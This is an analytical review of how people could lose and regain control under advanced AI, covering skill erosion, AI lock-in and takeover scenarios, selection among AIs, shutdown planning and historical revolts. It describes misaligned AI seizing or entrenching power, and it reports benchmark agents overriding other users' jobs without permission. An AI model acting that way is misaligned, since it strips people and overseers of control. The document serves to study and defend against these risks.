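People may keep the right to overrule an AI but lose the skill to judge when they should. The best-known evidence, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), comes from a study of 19 doctors in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They got an AI tool that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but could use it only on some days. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of examinations without AI in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 examinations without AI.

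That is a fall of about a fifth in a very short time, but the study had no control group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds, and the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also wants more studies to confirm the result.

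Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a coding task and had half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 percent on average and those without it 67 percent, with an especially wide gap on questions about finding errors in code. This shows that people learned less from one task, not that they lost a skill they already had. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with 354 people solving fractions, likewise found that people did worse on their own after having AI help. A 2018 study looked at longer reliance among accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than a decade. When the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

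People can lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The doctors' case is more serious, because a doctor who can't find growths unaided would struggle to notice that the AI is missing them. Lost skills would matter even more if people tried to take the work back from AI.

A sceptic can reply that patients care about what doctor and AI find together. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Suppose a hospital gained those 14 points whenever the AI was running and lost 6 points whenever it wasn't. Its patients would be better off on average as long as the AI ran in more than about 30 percent of examinations. That is a strong argument for using the AI, but the hospital would also become less willing to switch it off as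 the doctors' own skills declined.

### Who does the work

AI companies are handing over their own work especially fast. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code in September 2026, and that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

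The share of code that AI writes is a weak sign of lost human influence. Compilers have long produced nearly all the machine code that computers run, without programmers losing control of their work. Someone who stops writing code and starts directing others usually gains influence. The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant, because leading involves deciding what to do next. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, and human supervisors may still set the goals and reject work they don't like.

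The volume of code is harder to dismiss. Suppose an engineer can carefully read five times as much code each day as an engineer contributed in 2024. That covers only a ninth of what the average engineer now contributes, so the rest depends on automated tests, spot checks or other AIs. Engineers would have lost influence if they routinely approved work they couldn't understand, or if rejecting it delayed a project so much that nobody dared to do it. Anthropic's figures don't show whether either is happening. It would help to know how much of Claude's work people read, how often they reject it, and whether the project then changes course.

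The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that people outside AI companies lose bargaining power as employers stop needing them. The evidence on young workers, whom employers would probably stop hiring first, is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*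 (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak job market explains at least part of the decline.

AI may be closing some ways into a profession without reducing overall employment, which would fit all three findings. But hiring is a distant proxy for influence, because a graduate who finds work in another field can still vote, strike and pay taxes. The loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe would show up more directly if workers' share of national income kept falling, governments came to depend much less on taxing wages, and strikes stopped hurting employers.

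### Measures that nobody yet collects

Researchers have proposed better measures, but nobody yet collects them regularly. Sharma and colleagues want to follow the same users across many conversations, interview them, run randomised trials and compare different companies' models. They have published their rating instructions so that other companies can use them. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and check the answers for a political tilt. Such tests would detect a change in a chatbot's instructions, but they could miss an AI that recognised the test questions.

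*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for a person who takes advice from an AI. In simplified notation, the index at time *t* is

*D*(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(*t*)]

*V*(alone) is how well the person could have done without an AI adviser, judged by their original goals. E[*V*(*t*)] is how well they can expect to do by the same goals after dealing with the adviser until time *t*. A positive index means the advice has left them worse off, and a good adviser would make it negative. To estimate the index, researchers would need a comparison group without AI and a record of what people wanted at the start. The index leaves out the possibility that the AI changes people's goals.

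*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and combines everyone's power into a total. It doesn't examine people's ability to affect one another's power, so people living comfortably under AI rule might score well while deciding nothing beyond their own lives. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a scale from 0 to 1 that is meant to cover influence over civilisation. It doesn't specify how that influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest, so a democracy and a dictatorship could get the same score.

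According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing useful assistance from displacement and finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. The paper also suggests that long-term studies might detect a decline before its worst effects. Such studies would have to begin while people still have most of their influence, because without an early baseline nobody could tell how much they had lost.

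## Whether such a world would last

If people lose their influence, their future depends on whether the AIs in charge keep treating them the same way. The new order could last an extremely long time, decay until nobody is left, or change in people's favour. If it collapsed, people would not necessarily regain power, since another AI regime could replace it. People could therefore be permanently disempowered, in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, even if no single regime lasted.

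### How AI could make an order permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case for permanence. They assume that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and argue that institutions run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

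Constitutions and scriptures are short, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI institution could store a whole mind that understood its values in detail and could judge new cases. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Computers can also correct damaged copies. Suppose each copy of a digital bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With eleven copies, it is less than one in two billion. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

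**Preventing drift.** Even with perfect storage, AIs have to keep learning, and what they learn may change what they want. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. It could also reset working AIs often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. An institution very afraid of drift could ban philosophy or stop technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift, but they are less sure of this step than of the other two.

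**Preventing disruption.** The institution must also stop anyone from overthrowing it. In the extreme case, one loyal AI could watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and even at the slowest rate the cost would drop below $20 trillion a year in twenty years. They doubt that the institution would need so much surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Aliens could still defeat it, but Finnveden and colleagues don't expect to meet any for billions of years.

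### Why past regimes fell

No government has lasted remotely as long as this. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why, and argue that each could stop applying:

| Why regimes fell | Example | What could remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government, or something close to it |
| Leaders age and die | Communist policy in the Soviet Union and China changed under new leaders | AI rulers that don't age and have copies in many places |
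| New technology favours new values | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread | A lead too large to lose, or the end of major inventions |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it go ahead | Loyal AIs in place of human soldiers and police |

AI would clearly remove the problem of ageing leaders, but this may not extend their rule by much. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Automated armies probably matter more, because a ruler whose soldiers can't change sides has much less to fear from the population.

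AI alone doesn't prevent foreign intervention. One power or a close alliance would also have to control the whole world. If several AI powers remained, one could conquer another that was protecting people, or people could die in a war between them.

### Whether a misaligned AI could do the same

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone is likely to create it. They also assume that somebody has learned to align AI with chosen values, and they decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover.

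A misaligned AI exists because its makers failed to give it the values they intended, and it could have the same trouble with its own successors. Its problem would be easier in some ways, because it could copy itself instead of designing something new and, if it had no rivals, could take its time and keep using models it already understood. Its copies might still turn against each other if it had self-centred goals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict in this way, because each would want its own happiness.

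Stable values would protect people only if the AI valued their survival. An AI that always cared slightly about people would look after them for as long as it ruled, but one that spared them only because it feared retaliation could get rid of them once the danger had passed, without any change in its values.

### AIs that spend nothing on people

If no single AI rules, those that look after people have to compete with those that don't. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this as natural selection. In their model, an aligned AI uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses everything to make more copies of itself. Suppose helping people takes 5 percent of an AI's resources, and 50 generations of AI pass in one human generation. If people do nothing to favour the AIs that help them, the number of helpful AIs for every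 self-directed one falls to about

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

of what it was. The helpful AIs would lose more than nine tenths of their relative numbers in the time it takes a child to grow up.

Lo and Zhao also describe how helping people could benefit AIs. AIs that share code and hardware can all fail at once, and if people repair the helpful ones first, helping people works like insurance. This benefit shrinks as AIs get better at repairing themselves. If such failures happen in 2 percent of AI generations and helping people takes 10 percent of resources, selection favours no help at all once the AIs' own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what people can provide. This happens even if people always know which AIs to reward. In a world where people have already lost control, AIs would probably be well past that point.

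AIs can also copy themselves very quickly. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge recounted the blogger Scott Alexander's fear that this could lead to extreme Malthusian competition, in which AIs multiply until they have nothing to spare. Even an AI that wanted to help people might then lack the resources to do so.

In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why an agreement wouldn't always solve this. Everyone in an arms race would rather spend less on weapons, so they all gain from a treaty they can trust. But a "locust-like" AI, Carlsmith's term for one that wants growth for its own sake, has no reason to sign.

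An AI with other goals might keep up with a locust by growing just as ruthlessly and pursuing those goals later. An AI that wants paperclips can do this, but one that wants living people has to keep supplying them with food and air, unless it stores them as scans. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as a possible handicap for good values. He also notes that AIs that don't care what their successors value avoid using the resources that others devote to preventing value drift. Competition could therefore favour AIs whose concern for people is least likely to last.

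A way of life can also be outcompeted without anyone deciding to end it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so over thousands of years farmers took over nearly all the land. People living on land that machines could use more productively would be in a similar position, except that hunter-gatherers could take up farming, while biological humans couldn't become as productive as the machines.

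### A fixed share and a shrinking one

People could get richer for years while losing this competition. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people start with 1 percent of an economy that doubles every year for ten years. It then stops growing because it has run out of land and energy. In one version, people keep their 1 percent. In the other, their share falls by 30 percent a year. Land prices rise in step with the economy, so half the share buys half the land. All the figures below are relative to the start:

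| | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| People's income with a fixed share | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| People's income with a shrinking share | 1 | 29 | 0.8 |
| Land they can afford with a fixed share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Land they can afford with a shrinking share | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |

After ten years, the people with a shrinking share have 29 times their original income and might think they were doing very well. But if they had to rent their land at market prices, they could afford less than 3 percent of what they had at the start. Once growth stops, nothing makes up for their falling share, and by year 20 their income is lower than it was at the start. If the economy grows at a rate *g* and people's share falls at a rate *d*, their income rises only as long as

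(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) > 1

Fast growth can therefore hide a steep loss. This fits Duvenaud's expectation, described earlier, of a long comfortable period before land or energy becomes scarce.

But people don't need a fixed share to survive. Even a very small share could support them if somebody reserved enough land and energy for them. A guarantee of particular land and sunlight would therefore protect them better than a guaranteed income, as long as somebody enforced it.

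### Promises that lapse

People might obtain such a guarantee while AIs still needed or feared them, but the AIs would then have less and less reason to honour it. Lo and Zhao use the term "decoupling" for the moment when people can no longer restrict which AIs reproduce. In three simulated cases, helpful behaviour still averaged at least 87 percent of what AIs did during the first human generation after decoupling. In the long run it fell to 48, 38 and 20 percent, typically taking between 12 and 45 human generations to approach those levels. Twenty percent was too low for people to survive, since in that example they needed AIs to be helpful at least a third of the time.

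So people could live well for centuries under an arrangement that was slowly failing. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the numbers that go into them. The AIs in their model also don't plan ahead. Real AIs might notice that competition was eroding their concern for people and, if they cared enough, act to stop it.

AI could also make promises easier to keep. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who disagree could jointly design an AI that wants to enforce their compromise, and give it the military power to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise raises the possibility of strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. People would have to secure such an enforcer while they still had something to bargain with. They would also need to check for themselves what it wanted,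 because relying on other AIs to check would mean trusting the other side.

### How competition could end

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of failing to appear, even if the others have failed. Competition would then have a one in eight chance of deciding the future, assuming nothing else could stop it. The numbers are invented, but Assadi's point is that dismissing the danger requires high confidence in at least one of these conditions.

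A single ruler could care about people without falling behind, because it would have no rivals, but it would still have to prevent new ones from emerging. Duvenaud told Wiblin that even a coordinated civilisation would have to police agents that would otherwise consume its surplus, much as the body spends resources fighting cancer.

Several AIs could get the same result through a binding agreement. If each of them set aside the same proportion of its resources for people, none would fall behind the others. They wouldn't all have to care about people, because one that did could compensate the rest for taking part. A locust-like AI would refuse, but a large enough alliance might be able to contain it.

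A strong defence would let an AI protect people without anyone else's agreement. Forethought suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that their original owners could keep them forever. Carlsmith is less confident, and surprised at how often people assure him that defenders would have the advantage in space. People who owned a star would need AIs to defend it, so they would still depend on those AIs staying loyal.

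Protecting people also takes a smaller share of AIs' resources as those resources grow. If it takes 5 percent of an AI's resources in each generation, the number of helpful AIs relative to others halves in about 14 generations. If it takes only a billionth, the same decline takes almost 700 million generations. Competition would then be a very weak threat, at least while AIs could keep expanding. It is most dangerous while AIs are confined to Earth, where any land they leave for people is a noticeable share of their resources. This supports Nesov's view that most of the risk comes early. Duvenaud's later scarcity could still be dangerous if AIs filled the Earth long before they could make much use of space, or if they valued Earth for its own sake.

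Forethought expects more stability once nothing important is left to invent, because new technology has often upset existing powers. Assadi, however, observes that rapid change protects inefficient practices, since a better one may be out of date before it has spread. If change slowed down, competition would have time to eliminate them. Both could be right. The end of invention would make a single ruler more secure, but among many rivals, it could give those that spend nothing on people time to take over. One reader of Forethought's article similarly asked whether immortal AI institutions with conflicting values would bring back natural selection.

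Selection doesn't have to favour selfishness if somebody is directing it. *The Selfish Machine* argues that intelligent buyers can choose docile and obedient AIs, even in a ruthless market, but accepts that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. People who had lost control could no longer make that choice. A ruling AI could select AIs instead, but it would choose ones that obeyed it.

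### A halt imposed by AIs

Early AIs might also stop the race themselves, as Nesov describes, by blocking superintelligence until they know how to align it. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he points out that the first AGIs could transform the world without being much smarter than the smartest people. They could think faster, copy themselves easily, and combine what the copies learned. Companies would keep building more capable AIs, and society would keep handing over control. Eventually, some factions of AGIs could become influential enough to forbid building anything smarter.

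People who wanted to continue might fight the AIs, and Nesov expects the AIs' advantages to be decisive. People could then live for decades under rulers not much more intelligent than themselves. These rulers would have good reason to watch anyone who knew how to build AI. They might also treat people better than a superintelligence would, because people would still be useful or dangerous to them.

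Nesov accepts that the halt might not happen. The AGIs could find alignment easy and go ahead with superintelligence, or a reckless company could build it before the AGIs managed to organise. The commenter who expects AI to favour going faster thinks Nesov's scenario requires AIs to prefer the values they already have to the better values of something smarter. Many people have that preference, but the commenter sees no reason to expect it in AI. But an AI wouldn't need a sense of self to hesitate, because if it wants something, it has a reason not to build a powerful successor that wants something else. The objection is stronger for AIs that care only about finishing their current task, since they might not think about successors at all.

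If a halt did work, it would be encouraging for people. AIs that could stop each other from building superintelligence could probably also agree to leave people some land, though they might not want to.

### How groups of AI agents share resources now

Current AI agents often share resources badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each agent served a different user. It tested five leading models in 77 scenarios that involved sharing a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In every scenario, it was impossible for everyone to get everything they wanted.

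In the computing scenarios, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other achieved 30 percent, and teams that couldn't achieved 7 percent. Larger teams often did worse because many agents did nothing. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent.

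In the same scenarios, the GPT and Qwen models also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it. A system can therefore become more productive as a whole by overriding some of its members, and people in an AI-run economy would have to fear being among those overridden.

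The teams' problems were often easy to fix. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the computing teams and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams serving four or eight users then did better than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for a single agent. This fits the argument that a ruler or a shared set of rules can prevent much of the damage that separate agents cause.

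It is weak evidence about the long-term future, though. The agents were doing office work in short episodes, with no selection against those that served their users badly. They usually failed because they stalled, ignored information or acted before reading a message, not because competition had forced them to be ruthless. Much more capable AIs might avoid these mistakes and coordinate well enough to agree to take resources from people. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that systems that arise on their own may have no lead agent.

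### Whether it could improve on its own

An order run by AI might also become kinder to people without pressure from them. Finnveden and colleagues don't rule out that institutions that think hard about ethics would eventually come to behave similarly, even if they started with very different values. If that behaviour included generosity towards weaker beings, people would benefit. But an institution that feared drift could refuse to think hard about ethics, and a locust-like AI would have no interest in doing so.

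In one of Lo and Zhao's models, a larger human population can repair more AIs, which gives AIs more reason to help people and lets the population grow further. The same process can run in reverse. In 52 percent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, people reached the level of AI help that secured their growth within ten human generations. Luck made much of the difference. In one run, five early failures slowed the AIs down and gave people time to become numerous enough, while in another, with only one early failure, people declined towards extinction. Population growth can reinforce itself in this way only while AIs still gain something from human help.

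If an AI checked every successor against its original values, a slight concern for people could neither disappear nor grow. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could make everything permanent except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection, but a misaligned AI would have little reason to give people a vote.

People wouldn't necessarily be safer if the order remained open to change. Suppose each century has a 2 percent chance of a change that kills everyone and a 1 percent chance of one that protects people permanently. In the long run, two thirds of such worlds end in extinction. Halving both chances slows the process but doesn't change the proportion.

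## Whether people could regain control

People under AI rule might try to regain control by shutting the AIs down, voting to take back decisions, or rebelling. Their chances would depend on how much power the AIs had and how well people could live without them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". People are permanently disempowered only if regaining control is impossible; otherwise they still have a choice, even if it is a terrible one. The review applies this definition mainly to AI that actively undermines control, and mostly leaves aside over-reliance on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a looser test, "no clear path to regaining control", and explicitly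 includes cases where people passively give control away.

### Planning for the costly cases

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases an emergency plan on the distinction between scenarios where regaining control is costly and those where it is impossible. A response plan is no use in the second kind, so he wants governments to identify those scenarios in advance and change the conditions that would make regaining control impossible. He notes that these scenarios need not end in extinction and could instead leave people in a dystopia, or at the margins of civilisation, indefinitely.

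For the costly cases, he distinguishes AI that works against people from accidents, in which systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise or people come to depend on them too much. Because an AI working against people adapts, he recommends measures that officials step up deliberately and keep in place until they are sure the danger has passed. For accidents, he prefers circuit breakers that trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash.

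| Severity | AI working against people | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and computing centres | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and industry | Shutdowns across many countries at once |

If people contained an AI but restored power and networks while it could still resume operating, they would lose control again. Gruetzemacher says the surest remedy is to leave some shutdown measures in place indefinitely, though he doubts people would do this unless the damage had already come close to ending civilisation.

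The most severe measures could themselves kill huge numbers of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher's rule is to use a measure once the AI threatens about as much damage as the measure would do. Officials would also have to allow for uncertainty. Counting only lives, a shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *S*

Here *p* is the probability that the AI is taking over, *s* is the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *L* is the number of people the takeover would kill, and *S* is the number the shutdown would kill. Suppose a shutdown would kill 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people. If the shutdown were certain to work and the takeover would kill everyone, officials should act when the probability of a takeover is above 1 percent. If the takeover would kill half of humanity, as Greenblatt expects on average, the threshold would be 2 percent. If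 the shutdown also had only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold would be 20 percent.

If the AI would leave everybody alive and comfortable, *L* is zero, and no probability justifies the shutdown on these terms. People could justify it only by valuing self-government, or humanity's long-term future, above a great many lives. People could therefore have a way to regain control and reasonably refuse to use it because of the lives that would be lost.

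### Why waiting makes it harder

The number of people a shutdown would kill depends on how much they rely on AI. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters can do without it for a month, but one where AI runs the pharmacy and the intensive care ward can't. The same is true of food distribution and the power grid.

Regaining control is harder if AIs run production and security. If AI-run factories make the spare parts for power stations and water pumps, people who shut down those factories have to find another supply before the stations and pumps start to fail. If AIs also run the police and the army, people may not be able to reach the controls to shut the AIs down.

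Lost skills take time to rebuild because somebody has to teach them. Suppose a country needs 10,000 surgeons, and each experienced surgeon can train two more in a decade, so their number triples every ten years if none retire. A country with 3,300 surgeons left would have about 10,000 again in ten years. A country with only 100 left would need just over 40 years.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it. That is hard to believe for skills that people could relearn from books, recordings or foreign teachers. The model's more general prediction, that people lose skills faster than they regain them, is much more plausible, though the evidence on skill loss is mostly short-term so far.

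People might also stop wanting control back. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes the term "preference inversion" for when someone prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided, and discounts or denies the loss. The term doesn't cover people who hand over a task knowing what they are giving up. If most voters had undergone preference inversion, a party that promised to restore human control would be offering them something they didn't think they had lost.

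### What the recoverability model says

Sienicki and Sienicki also give recovery a place in the probability sum described earlier, in which *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *E* any of their three permanent endpoints. Recoverability, *Q*, is here the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if *C* happens, and irreversibility is *I* = 1 − *Q*. The part of the sum that involves a catastrophe is then

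P(*E* and *C*) = P(*C*) × *I*

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint is not enough to calculate *Q*, because the same event can cause more than one endpoint. If each of the three chances is 90 percent, the chance of avoiding all three endpoints could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety by *Q* alone. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a fifth of catastrophes are irrecoverable, which adds 2 percentage points to existential risk. A new safeguard then prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the irrecoverable ones. The chance of catastrophe falls to 3 percent, including a 1 percent chance of an irrecoverable one. *Q* has risen from a fifth to a third, even though catastrophe now adds half as much to existential risk.

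The equation is true by definition, so it can't show how likely any of these things are. Despite its name, irreversibility is a probability estimated in advance and doesn't measure how firmly an AI holds power. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

### Stopping AI before it consolidates power

People have the best chance of regaining control while an AI still runs on computers they own and needs services they operate. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without much more regulation, only AI developers are likely to be able to stop a hostile system before doing so requires wider disruption. At that stage, the developers might only need to shut down one data centre.

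To regain control, people would first have to realise that something was wrong. Automatic limits can take effect before anyone understands the problem, but someone has to decide to shut down a profitable system on suspicion, and the evidence is usually weakest when a shutdown would do the least damage. Shutting the system down also wouldn't undo what people and other systems had already done on its advice.

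Failures of today's AI agents show the problem on a small scale. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation with the agent: police entered an apartment, or somebody used a second device or called in an administrator. Companies that could limit an agent usually had only crude ways to do it. Figma disabled an entire design feature, and Bing capped the length of chats. An action could be undone only if the designers had arranged in advance to keep what that required.

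These agents were not trying to keep power, so the cases are weak evidence of how a hostile AI would respond. But they show how much people rely on having a place outside the system to act from. If AIs ran the police, the devices and the administration, people might have no such place.

### After a failed or partial takeover

An AI could fail to take over and still leave people without control, through the kind of disruption Chin and colleagues describe. Survivors might have plenty of engineers, fuel and grain but no way to bring them together. If no AI was working against them, their task would be to rebuild, as people have done after terrible wars.

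People would also be tempted to turn AI back on. A country that needed AI to manage its food supply before the attack would need it even more afterwards. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until people have checked them. He would judge a recovery partly by whether it preserves democratic government and leaves people free to change course. Otherwise, whoever controlled the last working power stations and computers could end up ruling everyone else.

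A partial takeover gives people much less time. Suppose an AI controls a tenth of the world's industry and doubles its output every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. The AI would control more than half in a little over three years. People would need to act while they still had an overwhelming advantage, but the AI might offer them peace and cheap goods. If several governments accepted separately, the others might no longer be strong enough to stop it.

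### Reversing a gradual loss by political means

If people lose influence gradually, they may still have their laws, elections and formal ownership when they decide to take it back, and they may not have to fight anyone. Reversing the loss through politics is therefore the least violent option, and perhaps the most likely to succeed if people start early. The main obstacle is the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a country that went back to using only human officials and managers could fall behind its rivals.

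Sahoo proposes that institutions can find the money and staff to rebuild human expertise only up to a "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, rebuilding would take so many resources, for so long, that no institution would consider it worthwhile when AI already does the job better. Sahoo does not specify where the threshold lies. The limit is more political than physical, so a war, a scandal or a religious movement might still persuade people to fund rebuilding that an ordinary budget committee would reject.

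Official ways to object could even make the loss of control worse. Sahoo worries that governments will set up public registers where people can contest AI decisions and auditors appear to review the complaints. If this process makes delegation look legitimate without changing any decisions, governments can use it to justify delegating more to AI. A register would be harder to misuse this way if it published how often objections succeeded and if a successful objection could suspend the system.

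Gruetzemacher's framework fits this route badly. He calls the process "slow capture" and classes it as an accident, for which he recommends circuit breakers. But a circuit breaker needs a sudden change to trip it, such as a crash in share prices, and there is none when people lose a little expertise each year. A fixed rule would work better. For example, it could require a government to prove every few years that it can run essential services without a particular AI supplier, and to replace that supplier's system if it can't.

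### Revolt under AI rule

Once AIs had secured their rule, people would have to overthrow it or persuade the AIs to give it up. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, a half-joking historical essay, compares AI to the Mamluks of medieval Egypt. Muslim rulers bought the Mamluks as slaves when they were boys, mostly Turkic at first, converted them to Islam and trained them for 10 to 15 years as elite soldiers. They seemed ideal servants, since their sons could not join them and their land went back to the state when they died.

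In 1250 the Mamluks murdered Turanshah, the new sultan, who had threatened to purge their leaders. They put his father's widow on the throne, and later a child of the old dynasty, to make it look as though little had changed. They also took control of buying and training new Mamluks. Their regime lasted 267 years. Its 47 sultans reigned for less than six years each on average, but those who were overthrown nearly always lost power to other Mamluks.

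The Ottomans conquered Egypt's Mamluk rulers in 1517, but this didn't hand power to the Egyptians. Mamluks remained a force in Egypt under the Ottomans until the early nineteenth century, when Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer of Albanian origin, destroyed them and founded a dynasty that held the throne until the revolution of 1952. AI regimes could likewise collapse repeatedly without people getting their power back.

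The comparison with the Mamluks has serious flaws. Ordinary Egyptians hadn't ruled before 1250 either, since Turanshah's family were foreigners, so the coup mainly replaced one small elite with another. The Mamluks also needed Egyptian farmers to feed them and shared a religion with most of their subjects. Both gave them some reason to govern tolerably, and AIs might have neither. They depended on a supply of boys from abroad, while AIs can copy themselves. But AIs need chips and a lot of electricity, and until they can produce these without people, their supplies may be easier to cut off than the Mamluks' were.

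The Chinese regained power about ninety years after the Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279. In 1351, labourers whom the government had drafted to repair the banks of the Yellow River rebelled. Rebels took over much of the Yangzi region, which supplied grain to the capital, while the Mongol commanders fought each other. In 1368 the armies of Zhu Yuanzhang, who came from a poor peasant family, drove out the Mongol court, and he founded the Ming dynasty. An observer in 1340, after sixty years without any sign of recovery, could have wrongly concluded that Mongol rule was permanent.

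The Chinese had advantages that people under AI might not have. They grew their rulers' food, paid their taxes and served in their armies, so they could do damage by refusing. An AI that ran its own mines, farms and factories would not depend on people for any of this. The Chinese could also make or capture the same weapons their rulers used. Even in China, most people gained no say in government. Zhu ruled as an autocrat and had tens of thousands of people executed.

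People would have the best chance of regaining control if the ruling AIs were divided. If AIs fought each other, one side might want human help, or the war might destroy the industry that kept all of them running. But people who allied with an AI would have to trust it after the war, and a war that ruined the AIs could easily make Earth unlivable too. No historical precedent offers any real hope for a revolt against AIs that are united and much more capable than people.

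### Keeping a way back

Most proposals for keeping recovery possible aim to let people live through a shutdown. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, power and medicine. He cites research on how to feed everyone after a disaster that kills crops or blocks the Sun, and says no state has acted on it. That inaction casts some doubt on his claim that resilience is politically easy. Resilience may provoke less opposition than a ban on advanced AI, but governments also neglect cheap precautions against disasters that have never happened.

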